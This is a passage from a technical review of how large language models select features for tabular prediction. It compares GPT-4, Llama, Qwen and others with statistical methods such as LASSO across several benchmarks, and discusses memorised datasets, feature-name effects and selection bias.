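2. They find questions that the large language model got wrong, and keep those on which GPT-2 is most confidently wrong.
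3. For each of these questions, they calculate how strongly each word affects GPT-2's score for the correct answer, and keep the top five words.
4. They put the questions in the prompt as worked examples. Each one has a sentence listing its five key words as important clues, followed by the correct answer.

The large model then gets a new question, lists the key words itself, and then answers. This is a name-then-predict reply, except that the model names words instead of columns. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event.

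| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Reasoning written by people | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Key words, random questions | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| Key words, questions chosen as in step 2 | 67.2% | 72.7% |

The full method improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by 11.9 points over answers-only prompts, but by only 1.2 points when the questions were random. Most of the improvement therefore depends on which questions are in the prompt. The answers-only prompts followed the method of earlier work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the key words. Measuring that would require a prompt with the same difficult questions and no key words.

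Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues does suggest that the key words affect accuracy. With five worked examples in the prompt, listing five key words for each instead of two raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 66.0% to 69.4%, and GPT-3's from 60.4% to 64.5%. With ten examples, going from five key words to seven made almost no difference.

Some individual results come from very few questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the sarcasm task rose from 75.0% with answers alone to 91.6% with AMPLIFY. The percentages in the main comparison are consistent with a test set of 36 questions, which would make the gain six questions.

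The key words in AMPLIFY's examples show what GPT-2 relies on, and GPT-2 was a poor predictor. After fine-tuning, it scored 29.1% on a set of commonsense questions where guessing scores 20%. The key words may still be useful hints, but they don't explain GPT-3.5's answers. A list of words also can't replace reasoning when a problem takes several steps. On school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, compared with 43.5% for examples with full reasoning and 22.7% for examples with answers alone.

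### Fewer features without reasoning

Selecting features can also improve predictions when the model writes no reasoning. Kabir and Munira (2026), in *From Many to Meaningful*, used language models to screen for chronic kidney disease. They compared prompts containing all of a patient's features with prompts containing a smaller selection, which included diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. Ten statistical methods, rather than the language models, had selected these features, using labelled records from a survey of 284 people in Bangladesh. Each prompt told the model to reply with a single token, 1 for kidney disease or 0 for none, so it could not write out a chain of thought.

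On the Bangladeshi data, which had 24 features, all four models scored higher with the shorter prompts. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people with the disease and the accuracy on people without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.77 |
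| Llama-3 8B | 0.50 | 0.54 |

These gains can't come from written reasoning. They may partly come from the labels, because the statistical methods chose the features using the same people the language models were then tested on. A hospital dataset of 400 patients in India gives a fairer test, since its labels weren't used to select the features. On that dataset, the shorter prompts raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.932, but GPT-4o-mini's slight improvement wasn't statistically significant.

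Llama-3's balanced accuracy on the Indian data rose from 0.50 to 0.76 when the prompt included fewer features, but its AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.849, meaning it became worse at ranking patients with the disease above those without it. With all the features, it had put nearly everyone on the same side of the cut-off, and the shorter prompt moved its scores to a more useful range. A different cut-off might have improved the original predictions without removing any features.

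The benefit of a shorter input also depends on how the prompt presents it. A follow-up paper, *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026), tried several formats and added Gemma-2, a model from Google. On the Bangladeshi data, selecting features raised Mistral's balanced accuracy from 0.56 to 0.77 when an instruction-style prompt listed the features, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.50 when a chat-style prompt listed them. Keeping all the features but writing them as sentences in the instruction-style prompt, instead of as a list, raised it from 0.56 to 0.72. On the Indian data, Gemma-2's balanced accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.82 with fewer features.

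Neither kidney study compared its selected features with the same number of randomly chosen ones, which would help separate the benefit of a shorter prompt from the benefit of including the right features. A name-then-predict prompt would not necessarily bring either benefit, because it keeps the features that Kabir and Munira deleted.

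## How do the choices compare with statistical feature selection?

Language models choose features much better than chance, but good statistical methods with labelled data usually choose slightly better ones. In one of the two main benchmarks, GPT-4 saw only feature names and came close to methods such as LASSO. In the other, which used smaller models, the statistical methods were clearly better.

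### Fourteen small datasets

Jeong and colleagues compared language models with ten statistical methods and random choice on 14 datasets, each with 7 to 27 named features. Half have a yes-or-no target, such as whether a bank customer is a high credit risk, and half have a numerical one, such as a house's price. Four of the datasets came out in 2023, after the models' training data ended.

The statistical methods included LASSO, mutual information and forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves predictions. The table gives the area under each method's selection curve, which is roughly the average test result of a regression as the share of features rises from 10% to 100%. The GPT-4 column covers the score, ranking and sequential procedures. An asterisk marks the 2023 datasets.

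| Dataset | GPT-4 | LASSO | Best of ten statistical methods | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | | |
| Credit-G | 0.756–0.771 | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.697 |
| Bank | 0.864–0.869 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.742–0.772 | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.813–0.823 | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.769 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.779–0.782 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.727 |
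| Australian cars* | 0.887–0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.786 |
| YouTube* | 0.845–0.855 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.695 |
| **Average error (lower is better)** | | | | |
| California housing | 0.583–0.595 | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.756 |
| Diabetes progression | 45.3–49.0 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| Wine quality | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Miami housing | 0.235–0.238 | 0.231 | 0.227 | 0.278 |
| Used cars | 1.42–1.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.40 |
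| NBA* | 0.060–0.158 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 1.180 |
| New York rideshare* | 1.70–2.10 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 3.16 |

All three GPT-4 procedures beat random choice on every dataset, even though the model was given no data. They also beat all ten statistical methods on Credit-G and YouTube. On the other 12 datasets, at least one statistical method did better than all three. The gap was often tiny, as on the Pima data, but on used cars LASSO's average error was 40% lower than GPT-4's.

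It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with one method at a time than with the best of ten, because an analyst can't know in advance which method will perform best. GPT-4's score procedure beat backward elimination on 11 of the 14 datasets, mutual information on six, LASSO on three and forward selection on two. Some of the ten methods performed poorly. For example, backward elimination did worse than random choice on the YouTube dataset.

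GPT-4's two outright wins may not be like-for-like comparisons, because the two methods didn't always give the regression the same number of columns. The regression needs a separate column for each category of a feature such as job type, so Credit-G's 20 features become 61 columns. For Credit-G, the top 10% was about six columns for LASSO, but two whole features, with all their categories, for GPT-4. On the six datasets with no such extra columns, LASSO beat every GPT-4 procedure, though sometimes by less than 0.001.

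A shortage of data doesn't explain GPT-4's wins either. It won on Credit-G, which has 1,000 rows, and YouTube, which has 588, but lost to the best statistical method on four datasets with fewer than 800 rows.

Smaller language models were less reliable. With the score procedure, the smallest Llama-2 model did worse than random choice on four datasets, and GPT-3.5 and the two larger Llama-2 models did worse on one dataset each. Jeong and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 models with an older method from Choi and colleagues, which compares the probabilities of Y and N. The older method beat the average of Jeong and colleagues' three procedures in 20 of 42 comparisons, so the newer prompts had no clear advantage.

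*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark without language models, helps show how strong GPT-4's statistical baselines were. It tested 14 selection methods and random choice on 71 real datasets. The top four for predictive performance were two measures of importance from decision trees, mutual information, and the F-test, which measures how strongly a single feature is related to the target. Of these four, only mutual information was among the ten methods compared with GPT-4. Forward selection did poorly, but it had a one-hour limit, after which the program chose any remaining features at random.

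The F-test and mutual information both score each feature separately, as GPT-4 does in the score procedure. Their strong results suggest that ignoring duplicate features does not seriously hurt performance on typical tables. A language model's disadvantage more likely comes from lacking information about how the features relate to the target in the specific dataset.

### Tables with thousands of columns

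Jeong and colleagues also tested GPT-4's scores on four census tables and three hospital tables with about 3,000 columns each. The census targets were whether a Californian had an income above $50,000, had a job, had public health insurance, or had moved in the past year. The hospital targets were kidney disease, lung disease and heart failure among 38,976 intensive care patients.

GPT-4 had far fewer than 3,000 features to score. The census tables have between 238 and 277 named features, and the hospital tables have 148. Most of the extra columns are categories or, in the hospital tables, measurements repeated for each of the six four-hour periods in a patient's first day in intensive care.

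When each method selected the top 30% of features for a predictor made of decision trees, GPT-4's selections did best overall on the census tables. On the hospital tables, they did as well as those of HSIC-Lasso, a relative of LASSO that can detect nonlinear relationships, and clearly better than random selections. The researchers built the hospital tables themselves from records that are not public, so GPT-4 can't have seen these exact tables in training.

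GPT-4 compares better with the other methods on these large datasets than on the small ones, but the competition was also weaker. The researchers left out forward selection, the strongest alternative to GPT-4 on the small datasets, because it would have taken too much computing. Most of these large datasets also have only a few highly predictive features among many weak ones, so general knowledge helps a lot. For example, doctors use creatinine to assess the kidneys, and a model can use that fact to pick it out from a list that also includes pupil size and cough reflex.

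### Agreement with importance measures

Jeong and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each language model's scores directly with six statistical measures. These were SHAP, permutation importance, mutual information, the Fisher score, and two kinds of correlation with the target. Larger models' scores generally agreed more with these measures, though not with any one in particular. The Llama-2 models' scores agreed only weakly with any of them.

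Two of the six measures, SHAP values and permutation importance, describe how much a particular trained predictor relies on each feature. The other four describe the data and involve no trained predictor. The SHAP values came from boosted trees, which are decision trees trained in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the permutation importance came from a regression. If a language model's scores agree poorly with the SHAP values, the language model may have misjudged the data, or the boosted trees may have relied on one of several similar features.

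### The first choice

A good rank correlation or selection curve doesn't guarantee a good first choice. However, the first point on the curve uses the top 10% of features, which is one feature on five of the small datasets: Give Me Some Credit, Pima diabetes, California housing, diabetes progression and wine quality. These have between 8 and 11 features each, and on them the first point is close to a test of a single choice. On Credit-G, it uses two of the 20 features. Jeong and colleagues plot these points but publish numbers only for whole curves.

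The areas sometimes allow a rough inference about which of GPT-4's choices were worse. On Give Me Some Credit, GPT-4's score procedure averaged 0.750, compared with 0.789 for the best statistical method. If the ten points on the curve count equally and the whole gap came from the first feature, the AUROC at that point would have to differ by almost 0.4. Guessing already gives 0.5, so the statistical method would need about 0.9 from a single feature. This is implausible, so GPT-4's later choices must have been worse too. The ranking procedure averaged 0.772, and a difference of 0.17 at the first point would explain its gap. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen a poor first feature and ranked the rest well, or chosen the best one and made small mistakes later.

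A direct test would be to train a predictor on each method's first choice alone and report the predictor's score on every dataset. Near-ties would also need to count as successes, since two features that predict almost equally well are both reasonable answers.

### A test with smaller models

Memar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about language models. They tested selection methods on six datasets with between 13 and 80 features. Three datasets involved predicting a category, such as whether a student drops out, and three involved predicting a number, such as a house price. The language models were Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each prompt contained the feature names and summary statistics, such as each feature's average, range and share of missing values, but no individual rows or labels. The models chose how many features to keep.

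The researchers trained boosted trees on each selection and tested them on five random splits of the data. For numerical targets they report R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictor explains. The rank in the table is each method's average position among the ten methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | AUROC | R² | Average rank | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.909 | 0.701 | 2.67 | 100% |
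| LASSO | 0.910 | 0.620 | 3.25 | 67% |
| Boosted-tree importance | 0.897 | 0.689 | 3.50 | 49% |
| mRMR | 0.889 | 0.692 | 3.67 | 49% |
| Boruta | 0.899 | 0.662 | 5.08 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.878 | 0.682 | 5.17 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, with examples | 0.823 | 0.573 | 7.00 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, first reinforcement-learning version | 0.799 | 0.596 | 7.67 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 0.819 | 0.571 | 7.83 | 30% |
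| Qwen2.5, second reinforcement-learning version | 0.817 | 0.567 | 9.17 | 32% |

All four statistical methods had a better average rank than any language model. They include mRMR, which selects features that are informative about the target but don't repeat each other, and Boruta, which keeps features that are more useful than shuffled copies. Llama 3.3 came close to Boruta but kept 61% of the features, compared with Boruta's 38%. Qwen2.5 did worst on student grades, where its zero-shot selection had an R² of -0.04, slightly worse than predicting the average grade for everyone. A predictor with all 30 features had an R² of 0.31.

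The main comparison gave the statistical methods two advantages. They generally kept more features than Qwen2.5, and Memar and colleagues had fitted them to the whole dataset, including the rows later used for testing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three of the methods, fitting them only to the training rows and limiting them to about a third of the features.

| Method | AUROC | R² | Features kept |
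|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree importance | 0.890 | 0.646 | 32.7% |
| LASSO | 0.877 | 0.631 | 32.7% |
| mRMR | 0.872 | 0.663 | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5, first reinforcement-learning version | 0.799 | 0.596 | 33.4% |

The statistical methods still did better than this version of Qwen2.5, beating it in all five splits on five of the six datasets, with a Parkinson's disease dataset the exception. Larger selections and access to the test rows therefore don't explain the statistical methods' advantage over the small model. The comparison is closer for Llama 3.3. Boosted-tree importance had a higher AUROC with a third of the features than Llama 3.3 had with 61% of them, but none of the restricted methods matched Llama 3.3's R² of 0.682. Because there were only five splits, Memar and colleagues report all these differences without claiming statistical significance.

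The reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5 trained on ten other datasets. For each prompt, the model produced four selections, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

$$R(S)=\text{performance}(S)-0.01\,\frac{|S|}{d}$$

where |*S*| is the number of features kept, *d* is the total number, and performance is AUROC or R². The first version trained for 500 steps, but the researchers used the copy saved at step 100, which had the highest average reward on two validation datasets. Compared with the untrained model, it improved R² from 0.571 to 0.596 but lowered AUROC from 0.819 to 0.799. The second version trained for 1,500 steps and was slightly worse than the untrained model on both measures.

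Training achieved little, as measured by the model's own reward. Keeping every feature lowers the reward by only 0.01, so returning the full list would have given an average reward of 0.899 on the three classification datasets, compared with about 0.796 for the first version's selections.

### Why the results differ

The two benchmarks' results differ less than their conclusions do. Jeong and colleagues call GPT-4 competitive with LASSO, but its score procedure did worse than LASSO on 11 of 14 datasets. In the later study, Llama 3.3 did worse than LASSO on five of six datasets. In both benchmarks, the larger language models usually did somewhat worse than LASSO, and the small ones were much less reliable. Model size is the most likely reason the conclusions differ, since most of the language-model results in the later study come from a 7-billion-parameter model.

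The prediction model may also matter. Jeong and colleagues used regression on the small datasets, while Memar and colleagues used boosted trees, which are little affected by irrelevant columns. With boosted trees, removing features has little benefit and can hurt performance, which helps explain why keeping every feature had the best average rank. A method that keeps only 30% of the features is therefore at a disadvantage.

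But the predictor is unlikely to be the main reason. In the experiments by Schäfer and colleagues, switching between five kinds of predictor changed a selection method's improvement over random choice by at most 5.4 percentage points, while switching between selection methods changed it by up to 15.8. They also found no evidence that matching the selection method to the predictor helps. GPT-4's good results on the census tables, where the predictor was also boosted trees, likewise suggest that the predictor isn't the main reason.

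The methods also had access to different data. Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, distinguish text-based selection, which uses descriptions, from data-driven selection, which also gives the model sample values. GPT-4 had only names, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 also had summary statistics. These statistics were of limited use because an average or a range doesn't show whether a feature is related to the target. Only the statistical methods had the target's value for each row.

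Neither benchmark includes the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 from 2024. Newer models may be better at identifying which features matter in general, but they still can't detect from feature names alone that a particular bank's records are unusual.

### Survey questions about vaping

*AI-Driven Feature Selection Using Only Survey Variable Descriptions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer language models on a US survey of 7,943 people aged 12 to 16 who had never used tobacco. The outcome to predict was whether they would report, at their next survey interview, having used e-cigarettes in the past 30 days. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 each scored 214 survey questions from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores over 15 runs. They then trained boosted trees on the highest-scoring questions.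 Boosted trees trained on all 214 questions had an AUROC of 0.768.

| Questions kept | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| 30 | 0.791 | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.779 |
| 20 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0.698 | 0.715 |

The models removed more than three quarters of the questions with little or no loss of accuracy. Their four top-50 lists had 31 questions in common, whereas independent random lists would share fewer than one on average. These shared questions covered family and friends, beliefs about risk, access to tobacco and exposure to advertising.

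The evidence that the selected questions predicted better than the full set is weaker. The researchers dropped anyone who had not answered every question in a set, which left 5,996 people for the full set and 7,081 for the 30 questions that Qwen2.5 chose. The smaller set therefore had more training data and a different test group. Only 305 of those 7,081 people had used e-cigarettes, so the test group included about 61 who had. The 0.791 result is also the highest from 36 combinations of model and list length, and it exceeds 0.768 by less than the standard deviation across repeated training runs.

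Zhang and colleagues did not run a statistical selection method on the same data. They note that their results match those of an earlier study of similar data, which used SHAP to select 44 questions. This suggests the models chose well, but it can't show whether LASSO or the F-test would have chosen better.

The four models differed most when the list was short. With 50 questions, their results were within 0.018 of each other, but with ten they ranged from 0.698 to 0.748. Order matters more in a short list, because a long one can include most of the useful questions even if they are ranked wrongly. Results for a single feature should therefore vary more between models than results for 30 or 50 questions.

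The scores changed little between runs. For each question, the standard deviation over the 15 runs was at most 12% of the average score. Another study compared rankings and found much less consistency. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average Kendall's W between 0.25 and 0.5 when models repeatedly scored the importance of personal attributes for survey answers. Kendall's W is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

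Both findings can be right. If ten questions have average scores between 0.78 and 0.82, small changes of 0.05 in their scores can completely reorder them. Stable scores therefore don't show that a model would name the same top feature again. Averaging over 15 runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, should give a steadier ranking than any single run.

### Combining language models with statistics

A language model can also help select features without making the final choice. *Feature Selection in the Age of Large Language Models* (Đukić and Sretenović, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on two datasets about employees leaving their jobs. In the paper's hybrid method, the model grouped features with similar meanings. The method then selected the highest-scoring features from these groups using a statistical measure, either the Gini index or Relief. The Gini index is based on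 the impurity formula used in decision trees, and Relief checks whether a feature differs between similar cases with different outcomes.

The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression. The selected sets have five features on the first dataset and ten on the second.

| Selection method | 24-feature dataset | 35-feature dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ranking | 0.621 | 0.795 |
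| Gini index | 0.807 | 0.761 |
| Relief | 0.755 | 0.776 |
| Hybrid with Gini index | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| Hybrid with Relief | 0.802 | 0.809 |

DeepSeek-R1's own ranking did very badly on the first dataset but beat both statistical measures on the second. Đukić and Sretenović suggest that language models do better when there are more features, but two datasets can't establish this, since they also differ in other ways. Prompts that included sample values raised the AUROC on the first dataset from 0.624 to 0.705 when the model chose ten features, but made little difference when it chose five.

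The hybrid was more consistent. It beat each measure used alone with the same number of features, on both datasets and with both predictors, by 0.017 to 0.065 AUROC. This makes sense because both measures score features separately and can choose several that carry the same information, while grouping features by meaning spreads the choices across different kinds of information. The benefit over using every feature was much smaller, and the hybrid scored lower than no selection with logistic regression on the second dataset.

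Li and Xiu (2025), in *LLM4FS*, propose a different combination, in which the language model itself applies the statistical methods to the data. They tested models newer than GPT-4, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. The data give the model information about the target that feature names can't provide, but the selection is then partly statistical, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the model learned in training.

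The gain from the grouping method is similarly hard to interpret. Đukić and Sretenović did not compare the method with one that groups features by their correlations in the data, without a language model, and then chooses the best from each group. The gain may therefore come from grouping in general rather than from DeepSeek-R1's knowledge of what the features mean.

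## Does the choice come from feature names, memory or data?

A language model that picks glucose as the best predictor of diabetes could be drawing on three sources. The word "glucose" may trigger medical knowledge learned from its training text. The model may also have seen this dataset in training and remember some of it. If the prompt includes patients' glucose levels and diagnoses, the model may infer the relationship from them. The experiments so far suggest that feature names contribute most. Memory inflates results on some well-known datasets, and models make poor use of values given in a prompt.

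The source of the choice matters when an analyst moves to a new table. General knowledge carries over if the new patients resemble those in the medical literature, but remembering one table doesn't help with another. Patterns in the values fit the current table, but they may be due to chance if it has few rows.

Researchers separate the sources by changing what the model can use.

| Change | Knowledge from names | Recall of the table | Patterns in the values |
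|---|---|---|---|
| Replace names with codes | removed | harder | kept |
| Move names to other columns | misleading | harder | kept |
| Alter unimportant digits | kept | harder | kept |
| Use a table the model can't have seen | kept | removed | kept |
| Leave values out of the prompt | kept | kept | removed |

### Changing the names

Memar and colleagues tested the effect of feature names on Qwen2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model in their benchmark. They prepared three versions of each of their six test datasets: one with the real names, one with meaningless codes, and one with every name moved to a different column. The summary statistics in the prompt stayed the same. When the model chose a misplaced name, the researchers trained the predictor on the column under that name.

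Memar and colleagues also kept the selections the same size in all three versions. They counted the features in each answer with real names and required the same number in the other two versions. They shortened long lists by dropping the features the model had ranked lowest, and repeated the request when a list was too short. Changing the names can change how many features a model picks, and boosted trees usually predict better with more features. If the model picked 20 features by name but only five by code, the predictor would probably do worse with the codes even if the names hadn't helped the model pick better columns. Unusable answers could bias the comparison the other way, because the main benchmark kept every feature when a reply was unreadable.

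| Average over three datasets | Real names | Codes | Misplaced names |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² (numerical targets) | 0.556 | 0.359 | 0.395 |
| AUROC (categories) | 0.775 | 0.759 | 0.767 |

Real names raised R² by an average of 0.196 over codes and 0.161 over misplaced names, but raised AUROC by only 0.016 and 0.008. The R² averages depend heavily on single datasets. Compared with codes, real names added 0.416 on the Parkinson's disease data, 0.141 on student grades and 0.032 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Without the Parkinson's data, the average gain over codes would be 0.087.

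The Ames data show most clearly that the model was following the names. R² fell from 0.886 with real names to 0.542 with misplaced ones, far below the 0.854 it reached with codes. The lists of names chosen with real and misplaced names had an average overlap of 0.363, measured as the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across both lists. For lists of equal length, that means a little over half the names were the same. The columns under those names did not overlap. On the other two numerical datasets, misplaced names did better than codes on average, but this may be luck, since a misplaced name leads to a more or less arbitrary column.

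All three versions also hid the names of the dataset and the target. This made it harder for the model to recognise a known table, but the model also had to choose features without knowing what they were meant to predict. In the main benchmark, where the prompts did not hide the target, the same model's selections had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.775 in this experiment. The experiment therefore probably understates how much names help in normal use, especially for categories. It also covers only one small model.

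Hiding names slightly but clearly increased a newer model's error in a related task. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write classification rules one at a time. In each round, their program, CLIPPER, showed the model up to 100 labelled rows, favouring cases that the earlier rules explained badly, and then scored the new rule on all the training data. When they replaced the names of the datasets, features, classes and categories with arbitrary identifiers, the average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8% with 250 training rows. The standard error of the increase was 0.2 points.

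That loss is about as large as the language model's advantage over a conventional search. In a separate comparison on seven of the datasets, with 1,200 training rows, CLIPPER's error was 0.9 points lower than that of a program that searched for rules in equally small samples. However, Gemini had labelled rows, so it could use their values to make up for missing names, which Qwen2.5 could not do. The renaming also hid the identity of well-known datasets, so some of the 1.1-point loss may come from losing the use of memorized data instead of general knowledge.

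### Recall of known tables

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes three things a model can retain about a table. Knowledge covers facts such as the column names and their possible values, learning covers the statistical relationships between columns, and memorisation means the model can reproduce actual rows.

A model can choose a good feature from learned relationships without memorising any rows. When Bordt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate rows of the California housing dataset, only 0.1% were copies of real rows, but the correlations between columns closely matched those in the real table. A model that has learned these correlations could rank the features well. Having seen an online tutorial that names the strongest predictor may also be enough on its own. A test for memorised rows can't detect either kind of knowledge.

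In a longer paper, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), also under the title *Elephants Never Forget*, used four tests for memorised rows:

- The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test removes one highly distinctive value from a row, such as a passenger's name, and asks for it.
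- The first token test asks only for the first token of the next row.

If a model consistently reproduces values that no one could guess, it must have seen them before. A failed test is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a different prompt might still extract the rows. For example, GPT-4 replied in an ordinary chat that it didn't know the feature names in a credit dataset from the company FICO, but it produced them when the prompt included examples from other datasets.

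GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets that were public before 2021. They also reproduced material from random rows of the Titanic passenger list, the Pima diabetes data, and the wine and iris datasets. On the other two, Adult (census records for predicting income) and California housing, they could reproduce only the first rows. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because online notebooks often print the top of a file. Meta's newer Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, also reproduced the first rows of popular datasets, but clearly reproduced random rows only for iris.

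The benchmark where GPT-4 selected features from names alone included the Pima and California housing data, so memory may have helped it there. But memory can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 also beat random selection on all four datasets released after its training.

To measure how much memory affects predictions, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 each table in four forms, with 20 labelled examples in the prompt. The original form matched the public file. The perturbed form slightly changed unimportant digits and disguised any names or identification numbers. The reworded form renamed each column without changing its meaning, for instance from "BMI" to "Body mass index", and rounded the numbers. The last form replaced the column names with codes and put the numerical columns on a common scale. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

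| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least partly memorised** | | | | |
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| **No evidence of memorisation** | | | | |
| ACS Income | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
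| Intensive care | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO credit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Rewording lowered average accuracy by about six percentage points on the memorised datasets but not on the others. The columns kept their meaning, so memory is the best explanation for the drop. Most of it came from Titanic and wine. Accuracy on Pima diabetes barely changed even though GPT-4 had memorised the table, so a famous dataset doesn't always give an inflated result.

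Replacing the names with codes had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy by about 15 points on the four unfamiliar datasets, where recall of the rows is unlikely to have helped. Not all of this drop is due to the names, because putting the values on a common scale also removed their natural units. Converting a glucose level of 180 to a standardised value of 1.5, for example, removes information that a model with medical knowledge could use. These experiments measure predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about feature selection.

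### New and private tables

A model can't have seen the rows of a table that was published after its training data ended, or of one that a hospital has kept private. Good performance on such a table therefore can't come from recalling its rows, but the model may still have learned the same relationships from similar data. For example, ACS Income was designed to resemble Adult, so a model that had learned from Adult what goes with a high income would have an advantage.

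Private tables can also have public descriptions. FICO's dataset requires registration, and the models produced its feature names but no rows. A pneumonia dataset that has never been online is a stricter test, and the models showed no sign of having seen its feature names or values. With 20 labelled examples, GPT-4 was 81% accurate on it and GPT-3.5 was 54% accurate, compared with 90% for a logistic regression trained on the full training data. GPT-4 could evidently make useful predictions without having seen the table.

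Whether a dataset is new also depends on the model version. The GPT-4 version in the prediction experiment had training data up to December 2023, so some of the supposedly new datasets, from 2022, were already public by then. Bordt and colleagues ran the memorisation tests on this version too and got the same results as with older versions. Datasets from 2023 are no longer new to current models, so repeating the earlier feature selection benchmark would require newer datasets.

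### Reading values in the prompt

Li and colleagues compared names and data directly, using the score procedure on ten datasets. Their data prompts listed pairs of values for one feature and the target, such as a patient's age and whether the patient had heart disease. Their text prompts contained only descriptions of the dataset and the feature. The researchers used 16, 32, 64 or 128 samples, kept the top 30% of features, and trained a regression on those features.

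GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models made better selections from descriptions than from values, except for the smaller Llama-2 model on classification tasks. Results with descriptions usually varied less between sample sizes. They also improved steadily with model size, whereas with values GPT-4 did much better than the other three models, which showed no clear trend.

On classification tasks, all four models selected poorer features with 128 samples than with 64. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of processing long inputs. A statistical program would not have this problem, since 128 samples are enough to estimate a correlation roughly, and more samples make the estimate more precise on average.

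Bordt and colleagues found the same weakness in a test where names and memory could not help. They generated random numerical features without meaningful names and labelled each example by whether a weighted sum of its features was positive. With two features and 20 labelled examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression, but they fell behind as the number of features grew. With eight features, GPT-4 improved steadily with more examples, yet even with 200 it only matched a simple method that copies the label of the most similar example. Models can therefore learn something from values in a prompt, but they need more examples than logistic regression does.

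The problem persists in at least one newer model. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of rows in Gemini's prompt from 100 to 200 or 400, the average error on their development datasets rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Having a program do the calculations worked better. The program found the best single condition for each feature, such as an age above 40, and added these conditions to the prompt with statistics from all the training data. CLIPPER had a lower error than the conventional search with full data at eight of nine training sizes when it had these hints, but only up to about 500 rows when it didn't.

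A model that can run code doesn't have to estimate relationships by reading the data. Kumar and colleagues also gave the rule-learning task to general-purpose coding agents, which often wrote their own search programs and used the results. A test of what a model can infer by reading should therefore turn off code execution.

### When a familiar name misleads

Jeong and colleagues give selection bias as one reason that feature names can be a poor guide to the data. The earlier example of a bank that turns away people with low incomes is a case of this. Suppose that 40% of the bank's applicants have a low income, and that 30% of applicants in each income group have recently missed a payment. Without a missed payment, the risk of default is 35% for applicants with a low income and 5% for the rest. A missed payment adds ten percentage points in both groups.

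Now suppose the bank starts to turn away nearly everyone with a low income, so that only 2% of its borrowers have one. Nothing else changes.

| | All applicants | Accepted borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low income | 40% | 2% |
| Default rate with low income | 38% | 38% |
| Default rate with higher income | 8% | 8% |
| AUROC of income alone | 0.725 | 0.537 |
| AUROC of missed payments alone | 0.566 | 0.634 |

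Income is as closely tied to each person's risk as before, but it hardly varies among the accepted borrowers, so it can't separate many defaulters from the rest. Missed payments become more predictive because most of the defaults from low income are gone, and they are now the best single feature. A model given only the feature names gets the same prompt for both tables, so it is likely to choose "income" for both.

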